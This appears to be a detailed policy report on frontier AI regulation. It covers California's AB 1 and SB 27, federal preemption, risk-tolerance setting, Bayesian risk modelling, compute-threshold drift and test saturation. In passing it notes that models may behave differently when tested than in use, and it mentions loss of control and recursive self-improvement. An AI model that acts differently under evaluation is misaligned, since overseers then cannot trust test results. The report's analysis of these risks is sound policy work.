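AB 1, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would overhaul SB 53. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that it would add evaluators inside companies and "actual enforcement". It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold tenfold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the European Union uses. The evaluators could notice a badly chosen test cutoff before a release, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on what developers disclose.

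SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer may use for AI research and development, and set minimum spending on safety and security. Developers would have to wait before using a new model for AI research. The bill could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow or how advanced they become, which the government could change over time.

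A movable limit can keep up with the technology without a new statute each time, a flexibility SB 53 lacks. But even a movable limit has to use the right measure. The pseudonymous commentator Roon supports parts of SB 27 but worries about its cap on the proportion of computing power a company can use for AI research. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with five times as many chips as its rival could do five times as much research. A company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. The cap would slow research relative to the rest of a business without necessarily slowing it overall.

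California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is co-sponsoring both bills with Encode. At least one OpenAI employee has publicly supported the bills. Mowshowitz endorses both and expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form. A year earlier, he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation to endorse a bill like SB 27. He now thinks the risk of self-improvement within a year justifies taking that chance.

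### Federal override of state law

The California bills would matter less if Congress overrode them. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER later grew. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it harmful on balance because of its sweeping override.

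FRONTIER's July version narrowed the bill's override of state law. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still have protected children, regulated the use of AI and applied their general laws. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, presented the change as an answer to critics of the earlier draft. Yet Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The clause would probably have blocked much of AB 1.

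The sponsors wanted a single national framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), which would spare developers from meeting different requirements in every state. But if Congress chose weak requirements, the override would also prevent states from setting stronger ones. Anthropic's draft would have made this problem worse because it gave the federal regulator no power to strengthen its standards. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators also considered an override in September, in a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

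By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer might therefore have to satisfy both federal evaluators and California's, but California could still act if the federal standard was weak or late. Congress could bring the override back in negotiations, since only one of the three bills, SAFE, has a Republican sponsor.

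### Support for and opposition to a federal mandate

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown companies could not be trusted to make the rules for their own products. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests. FRONTIER requires audits but leaves the thresholds to developers. ARI had welcomed the July version as an improvement but said it needed "critical changes".

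Large companies have also asked for regulation, though they differ on the details, and a company that sincerely wants regulation can still prefer a version that leaves it most of the decisions. Newsweek reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks governments will have to pass laws in 2027 that set out how far AI can safely go. In its blueprint, OpenAI supports federal evaluations and liability for severe harm, but expects private assessors to do much of the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states its liability rule as a single principle, which lawmakers would still have to turn into a workable standard.

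Others oppose strict federal requirements. In June the White House was sceptical of imposing them on companies, according to Axios. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), though not all of them wanted weaker rules. Opponents of a mandate can point out that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September though no law required it to. They can also argue that officials who stopped Anthropic's models without publishing their reasons should not receive a permanent power to block models.

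The first point shows only that one company acted carefully once. The second is a stronger objection to a broad licensing power, but officials have already shown that they can restrict models without a new law. FRONTIER's July version would have made its emergency orders the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still have cited other grounds, such as export controls, but a company facing an emergency order would at least have known the reasons, the time limit and where to appeal.

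## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A power to block dangerous models is of limited use until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. FRONTIER would leave that decision largely to private verification organisations, while the state laws already in force leave it to developers, who have rarely expressed the acceptable level of risk as a number.

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

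Every company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance that the model will contribute to harm, even if nobody has calculated that chance. Setting a capability threshold also means accepting some risk, though less visibly. Suppose a developer requires stricter safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of building a biological weapon. The developer has then decided that a 90 per cent increase is acceptable without those safeguards. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many people are trying to build such a weapon and how often they would succeed without the model, and the threshold includes neither figure.

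An assessment of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes each capability threshold as "an implicit risk tolerance". It gave one developer's framework a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework does not define the "severe harm" that the developer promises not to tolerate. The assessment recommends that the developer state the most risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a number of deaths or amount of damage.

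Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared leading developers' cyber thresholds and found similar gaps. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which each company can interpret differently. A few contain numbers. The start-up Magic refers to a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta refers to software flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity, but the company later dropped it for reasons the researchers could not establish. These figures all describe what a model can do and do not specify how likely an attack is.

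### Who gains and who bears the risk

The case for government-set thresholds is strongest on the question of how much risk is acceptable. The developer collects the revenue from a model, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and they cannot avoid the risk as a nervous passenger can by not flying. Jackson and colleagues add that when one group controls a risk and another bears it, public opinion can be slow to force a change in safety standards.

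A release can be profitable for a developer even when its expected harm to society exceeds its benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would earn the developer $500 million and benefit its customers by another $200 million, but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, which exceeds the combined gain of $700 million. But if the developer were liable for the damage and could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $100 million, and the release would still look profitable. Liability would therefore narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the total expected damage, but not close it.

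Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, reach a similar conclusion about Norway's offshore oil industry, where regulations tell operators to set their own limits on the risk of major accidents. Using expected utility theory, which compares choices by their average value across possible outcomes, they argue that limits set by industry would not generally serve society. They conclude that if a country uses such limits, its authorities should set them.

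This argument shows that developers are badly placed to choose the limit, but not that governments will choose it well. Officials have their own goals, such as President Trump's wish to keep America's lead over China. Voters can at least remove a government, whereas they have no say over a company's board. People in other countries have no say over either, although an attack could happen anywhere. The argument also applies mainly to the limit, and is no reason to think officials would design better tests or filters than developers do.

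### What experts said about who should decide

Experts share the distrust of developers acting alone, but many do not want governments to act alone either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford. In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

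| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement in favour of companies deciding alone scored lowest in the survey. Participants strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

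The neutral average score for governments and companies setting thresholds together is harder to interpret. The survey's example, in which governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds, is close to what many reformers propose. Participants preferred panels, but a panel's advice has no force until an authority adopts it. They also agreed that government should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). A regulator that set the limit after consulting a broad panel would fit most of these answers, though the survey did not test that arrangement directly.

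Participants from the private sector were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from a level of acceptable risk, rating the idea −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The size of the gap is uncertain because they made up only about a fifth of the participants who stated their sector, but lower support is to be expected from people whose employers might have to comply.

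The survey is better evidence of what experts distrusted than of what works. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they collected the answers before the state laws and the incidents of 2026. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which supplied several of the survey's definitions, so the survey's results are not fully independent support for that paper's method.

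### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues' method starts from a risk limit and works back to capability thresholds, which requires a risk model. A complete model isn't feasible for a general-purpose technology, so analysts would start with a few important scenarios. From these they would work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Developers would then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

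Setting a risk limit means choosing which harms it covers, over what period, and how to express it, as well as the number itself. A limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one for all AI harms, since it covers only part of the total. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning cycle but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit should also be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

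Regulators must also choose the baseline from which they measure an increase in risk. The baseline could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. If developers could also count the models they expected competitors to release, each could justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others were about to do so.

There is also no agreed way to set the acceptable level of risk. Regulators elsewhere have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, copied limits from other industries or, more rarely, weighed costs against benefits. Copying gives no clear answer because the yearly probability allowed for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Weighing costs and benefits requires putting a value on human life and on scientific advances that may never appear in a company's revenue. Koessler and colleagues point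 out that developers already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the public discussion early.

They want risk limits to inform decisions for now, not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose if the capability brought large benefits, or if there were good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible advice for an honest analyst, but it gives a self-interested developer an easy excuse to exceed the limit. Another of their suggestions would make the exception safer. A company that exceeds the limit could be required to notify the regulator, and perhaps to get permission before going ahead.

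### A harm total is not a probability limit

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as part of a move towards measurable risk thresholds. But that figure, like the 100 deaths in xAI's framework, sets only the size of the harm, not how probable the harm is allowed to be.

Suppose two developers consider the risk that an attacker uses a model to kill 60 people. One accepts a 1 in 100 chance of this each year, and the other accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The attack meets the law's definition of a catastrophe in both cases, so the harm total is no basis for choosing between the two levels of risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability would rule out the first developer's plan.

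A single harm total also puts an attack that kills 51 people in the same category of catastrophe as one that kills 50,000. A regulator can avoid this by setting a lower acceptable probability for disasters that kill more people. Dutch nuclear rules, for example, lower the acceptable probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

### How an estimate can move the threshold

The biological weapon example, with new invented figures, shows how much the result depends on the estimates. Suppose people attempt 50 attacks a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk of a disaster is then about 1 in 2,000. A model that triples the success rate raises that risk to about 3 in 2,000, an increase of 1 in 1,000. If the government allows a model to add no more than 1 in 5,000, this model adds five times the limit.

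Now suppose the developer's analysts think each unaided attempt has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. The model, its test results and the legal limit are unchanged.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yearly risk from fifty attempts | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Risk added by a model that trebles success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
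| Result under a limit of 1 in 5,000 | Fails | Passes |
| Highest success rate the limit allows | 1.4 times the unaided rate | 5 times the unaided rate |

The last row gives the capability threshold that follows from each estimate. Safeguards are required once a model raises attackers' success rate by 40 per cent under the higher estimate, but only once it makes them nearly five times as successful under the lower one. Whoever supplies the estimates therefore helps set the threshold, even if the government has fixed the limit in law.

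No single body has all the information needed for these estimates. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people want to attack, how skilled they are and where society is vulnerable. In the example, the number of attempts and the unaided success rate are facts about attackers, so a government agency is the better source for both. The developer's trial can show whether the model triples the success rate. A regulator that published a limit but let the developer supply every other figure would have much less control than it appeared to.

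Koessler and colleagues suggest several checks on estimates biased in a company's favour. Regulators could verify the company's figures, or require it to use more outside assessors. A company could also divide an attack into stages, such as devising the weapon, acquiring the materials and releasing the agent, and have a different person estimate the model's effect on each. Someone who sees only one stage cannot easily steer the final result. But if all the assessors err in the same direction, their errors multiply. Five probabilities that are each 37 per cent too low produce a combined estimate ten times too low, which is enough to turn a failure into a pass in the example. Regulators would probably need to make some estimates of their own.

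### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Better methods could narrow the range of plausible estimates. In a January 2026 study of cyber thresholds published by the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. When there is new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

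The researchers illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. In their sample network, the AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked links in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing.

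Invented figures for the filter show why the links matter. If it lets through one message in ten, an attacker who sends 1,000 ordinary messages reaches 100 people and gets 12 clicks. With AI, the same attacker gets 54. If the company improves the filter to let through only one in fifty, the AI messages reach 20 people and get about 11 clicks. The better filter offsets the advantage AI gave the attacker, even though the model is as capable as before. A capability threshold on its own would not reflect that change, but a network could include it and show how much risk would return if the filter failed.

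The study proposes a method, but its example does not produce a threshold a regulator could adopt. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a standard way to turn test results into probabilities. Data on attacks that use AI are scarce, experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and security companies may exaggerate dangers to sell their products. Somebody would also have to keep the network up to date. They add that society would still have to decide what counts as "intolerable" even if the measurements were precise.

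*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attack scenarios as a Bayesian network and compares estimates from human experts with estimates from language models. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to collect the experts' estimates. Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the results, and the experts may then revise their figures before the researchers combine them. The experts give a range around each best guess, and the procedure includes steps to reduce overconfidence.

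Such procedures improve the use of expert judgement, but they can't replace missing facts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found that people struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data for comparison. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, it will become harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it. Researchers may then have to rely on trials with volunteers to measure the difference an AI model makes.

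### The charge of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that a limit such as 1 in 5,000 looks scientific but rests on guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A participant in the public consultation that accompanied the expert survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". In practice, a tenfold disagreement like the one in the biological example would not be unusual.

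Replacing the numbers with words doesn't remove the uncertainty, though, and it makes the estimates harder for outsiders to challenge. The European code requires developers to estimate risks but lets them express the result as a label such as "moderate", or as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". One developer might write "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 100 and another for 1 in 10,000, and a regulator who read only the labels could not tell the two estimates apart.

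Analysts can also publish a range instead of a single figure, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks. But if the range includes the limit, the rule must determine what happens. Suppose experts give the higher estimate in the biological example a 20 per cent chance of being right and the lower one an 80 per cent chance. The model passes under the lower estimate, but the average added risk, weighted by those chances, is about 1 in 3,600, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 5,000. The developer could honestly report that the model is probably within the limit, and the regulator could still refuse it because the average risk is too high.

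A regulator that sets a probability limit should also specify whether the most likely estimate of a model's risk, the average estimate or a more cautious one must fall below it. That choice determines who bears the burden of uncertainty, so the case for government making it is as strong as the case for government setting the limit.

The objection is strongest where analysts have almost no data. Defenders have long records of phishing, but Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for a loss of control over an AI system. An estimate of that risk could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, in which case a precise legal limit would add little. Experts in the 2024 survey were neutral on average (a mean score of 0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release. Support was much stronger (1.49) for having the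 company examine the model further before releasing it. For loss of control, a regulator might do better for now to set thresholds for a model's capabilities and behavior, and require the developer to explain how much risk it thinks remains.

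## Keeping thresholds meaningful across model generations

A limit on risk can remain in law for decades, but developers replace the models it governs within months. To keep a requirement consistent, a regulator must decide what to hold constant: the number in the law, the test, the ability that triggers safeguards, or the risk to the public. Holding one constant usually allows the others to change.

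### Fixed compute thresholds

The European Union's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, compared with 10²⁶ in the three US states. When European lawmakers chose their threshold in 2023, hardly any model exceeded it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Inflection-2 was still the only model available in the EU in July 2024 that was officially reported to exceed it, although outsiders estimated that GPT-4 and a few others did too.

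By April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, and two with more than 10²⁶, the American one, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them can afford the largest training runs. A regulator with a fixed threshold would have to supervise every model above it or raise the threshold.

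These counts are rough because developers often keep their compute figures private. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes are above 10²⁵, the latest from mid-2025, and another 22 that might be. It inferred many of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that outsiders put at 2 × 10²⁵ could therefore be below the European threshold. A regulator can demand the developer's own records, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check them.

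Better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years it is 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ, which reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, or after about 2.1 years. From then on, a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

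The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate, restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year from the length of tasks models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and ninefold among the most efficiently trained models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold.

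| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a 10²⁶ ability to need only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| 6-fold (the newer central estimate) | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

At the newer central estimate, the compute needed to match a model at the threshold falls tenfold in about 15 months, less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill. The rate may differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute in larger training runs. If so, small developers gain less from the same methods, and the decline could slow if the largest training runs stopped growing.

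Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the largest training runs are also growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is a reason to raise it. After three years of sixfold yearly efficiency gains, the EU would have to divide its threshold of 10²⁵ by 6³, or 216, to keep covering the same ability, which gives about 5 × 10²². To keep covering only models near the frontier, it would have to multiply the threshold by 5³, or 125, which gives about 10²⁷. The second threshold would be 27,000 times the first.

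This explains why informed people disagree even about whether to raise or lower thresholds. *The Closing Window* would lower them because it focuses on models that could cause a catastrophe, which remain just as dangerous when they need less compute to train. It adds that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, which requires raising the threshold as the frontier moves. They don't think compute can track a specific ability over time, a view the arithmetic supports.

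### Compute that the threshold misses

A developer can also get more ability from a model without training it further, by running it many times. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because the attacker can check immediately whether one succeeded, but less well for biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory.

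Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the European and former US thresholds don't count computing at the time of use. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. Computing at the time of use is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

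A regulator could try to monitor use as well as training. Ansari rates 20 methods for doing this and finds that major companies already run the basic technology for 15 of them. But the methods work mainly when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. None would be adequate against a determined state, and people who download a model's weights can run it on their own machines. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

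Another way to stay below a threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a recital in the EU's AI Act that partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. But a company might spend 2 × 10²⁴ operations generating answers from a strong model and 5 × 10²⁴ training a smaller model on them. Its total of 7 × 10²⁴ is still under the threshold, even if the strong model took 10²⁶ to train. Adding the strong model's training compute would close this gap, but it would also cover many weak models trained on only a few of its answers. A company using a rival's model also may not know how much compute that model took to train.

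A compute threshold can also miss specialised models that may pose systemic risk. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still bring it under the stricter rules. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This power makes an imperfect threshold less of a problem, provided that officials notice the models it misses.

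### Tests that stop distinguishing models

Keeping the same test seems more direct, since it measures what a model can do, but tests saturate. Once most models score near the top, the results no longer separate a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly models can approach that point. The best model scored 8 per cent when the exam was published in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. A regulator who set a cutoff of 50 per cent in 2025, expecting only a distant and exceptional model to reach it, would already have seen a model pass it.

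When a harder test replaces an old one, it needs a new cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the rule without anyone noticing. One safeguard is to give both tests to the same models. If models that score about 80 on the old test score about 35 on the new one, a cutoff of 80 should become 35. A developer who chose 50 instead would relax the requirement while appearing to adopt a tougher test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar idea more widely, placing models on a common scale of capability even if they took different tests. The conversion is reliable only if both tests measure the same ability, so a cutoff on a test of biological knowledge can't be converted into one for a test of laboratory skill.

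Even a good test is better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. One success proves that a model can do something, but failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or too few attempts. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts could then expect about 30 successes. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, which further weakens the evidence from a reassuring result.

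Anthropic ran into this difficulty in May 2025, while preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a third level of safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could not clearly rule it out either, though it had done so for every earlier model. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, with filters aimed at these weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights, and continued to study the model. It could still rule out the need for the next level.

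This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra in August 2026. In effect, each company changed the trigger for safeguards from proof that a model was dangerous to a lack of proof that it was safe. But as tests saturate, there will be more and more dangerous abilities that developers can't rule out, and a precautionary rule will then apply to every new frontier model, regardless of the differences between them. That is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter, but much harder to sustain when it is a pause or protection against theft by a state.

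### The same ability in a changing world

A rule that describes an ability in words can outlast any one test, but it usually compares the model with a baseline, and the baseline changes. Suppose a model triggers safeguards if volunteers who use it succeed at least 1.5 times as often as volunteers with only a search engine. At first, 2 per cent of the search-engine group succeed. With a new model, 2.8 per cent succeed, which is 1.4 times the baseline and below the cutoff. Search engines then build in that model, so the next control group starts at 2.8 per cent.

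If this happens four times, the success rate rises to 2 × 1.4⁴, or about 7.7 per cent. Attackers are then nearly four times as likely to succeed, although no single model reached the cutoff. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the original group's result. But people who have never learned anything from an AI model will be hard to find, so the regulator would have to compare volunteers tested years apart, who may differ in education and equipment.

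Under European law, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition is relative, the standard rises as better models appear, without any amendment. This keeps regulators' attention on the newest systems, where surprises are most likely, and spares developers of older and smaller models the paperwork.

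A purely relative threshold is a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs, however. A model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become less dangerous when a competitor releases a better model, but it could drop out of the strictest category. The best model of a weak generation might also fall into that category without posing a serious threat. A relative threshold therefore works best for choosing which models to examine, with a fixed description of dangerous abilities used to decide which safeguards they need. Officials would also need to know about unreleased models, or they would compare models against a frontier that the leading companies had already passed.

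In principle, it is best to hold the risk constant. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year means the same thing when models improve, attackers multiply or hospitals get better vaccines, and the capability threshold derived from it can rise or fall in response. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the limit. Until one does, regulators cannot tell whether they have kept the risk constant.

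### Procedures for updating a threshold

Since every kind of threshold drifts, the procedure for changing it matters nearly as much as the original figure.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time needed | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revision | Developer | Days to months | Internal approval and published reasons |
| EU delegated act | European Commission | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | National experts consulted; Parliament or member states can object |
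| California's annual review | Legislature, on a department's advice | Usually a year or more | Public comment, published criteria and a vote |
| US agency rulemaking | Agency | Often a year or more | Public comment and review by courts |
| Sunset clause | Whoever must renew the rule | A date fixed beforehand | The rule lapses unless someone defends it |

Developers are the fastest, as Anthropic's five policy versions in five months of 2026 showed, but they need no outsider's agreement.

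Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state. The change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

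That procedure is reasonably quick, but the Commission has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that officials would brief member states in September on plans for an update (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). LexisNexis listed the review among the Commission's 2026 priorities (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and governments (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, 2026). In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

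By contrast, the EU amended other parts of the AI Act through its full legislative process in under eight months. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, 2026), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) is dated 8 July 2026. Deciding to update the threshold was therefore a bigger obstacle than the procedure for doing so.

California chose to keep its legislature in control of which developers SB 53 covers. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill records that lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust this by regulation. They left only yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology, which must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover its model, whether the definition is simple, whether outsiders could verify coverage, and what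 thresholds are used federally and internationally. These are good criteria, though they favour compute thresholds over tests of ability, which nobody can run before training.

If the legislature passed a bill in the autumn of 2027, the new figure would normally apply from January 2028, a year after the department's first recommendations are due. By the newer central estimate, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen sixfold over that year.

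Agency rulemaking lies between the Commission's delegated power and California's annual bill. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final rule, which companies or campaigners can challenge in court. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval. Agencies can draw on expert staff and don't need a legislative vote, but litigation can delay a threshold for longer than a model generation lasts.

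A sunset clause forces somebody to reconsider a rule by making it expire. This helps when rules are neglected, but a deadlocked legislature could let a necessary safeguard lapse even if everyone agreed that some version should continue. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping the duty and letting only the number expire, with a stricter number taking effect if nobody acts. The industry would then have a reason to support a timely review. By contrast, the Commission's power over the threshold, which lasts for five years from August 2024, renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

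Legislators could try to avoid these procedures with an automatic formula, which the AI Act does not contain. If the formula lowered the compute threshold each year in line with algorithmic progress, someone would have to choose the rate. A threefold annual rate would divide the threshold by 9 after two years, while a sixtyfold rate would divide it by 3,600. A formula that covered the 20 largest training runs would avoid that choice, but a developer would not know whether the law applied until it knew what its competitors had trained.

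### Telling an update from a weakening

A change to a threshold is a justified update if new evidence shows that the old threshold no longer tracks the danger and the new one protects the public at least as well. It is a weakening if it allows more risk. A government may sometimes have good reason to accept more risk in return for larger benefits, but it should then say so.

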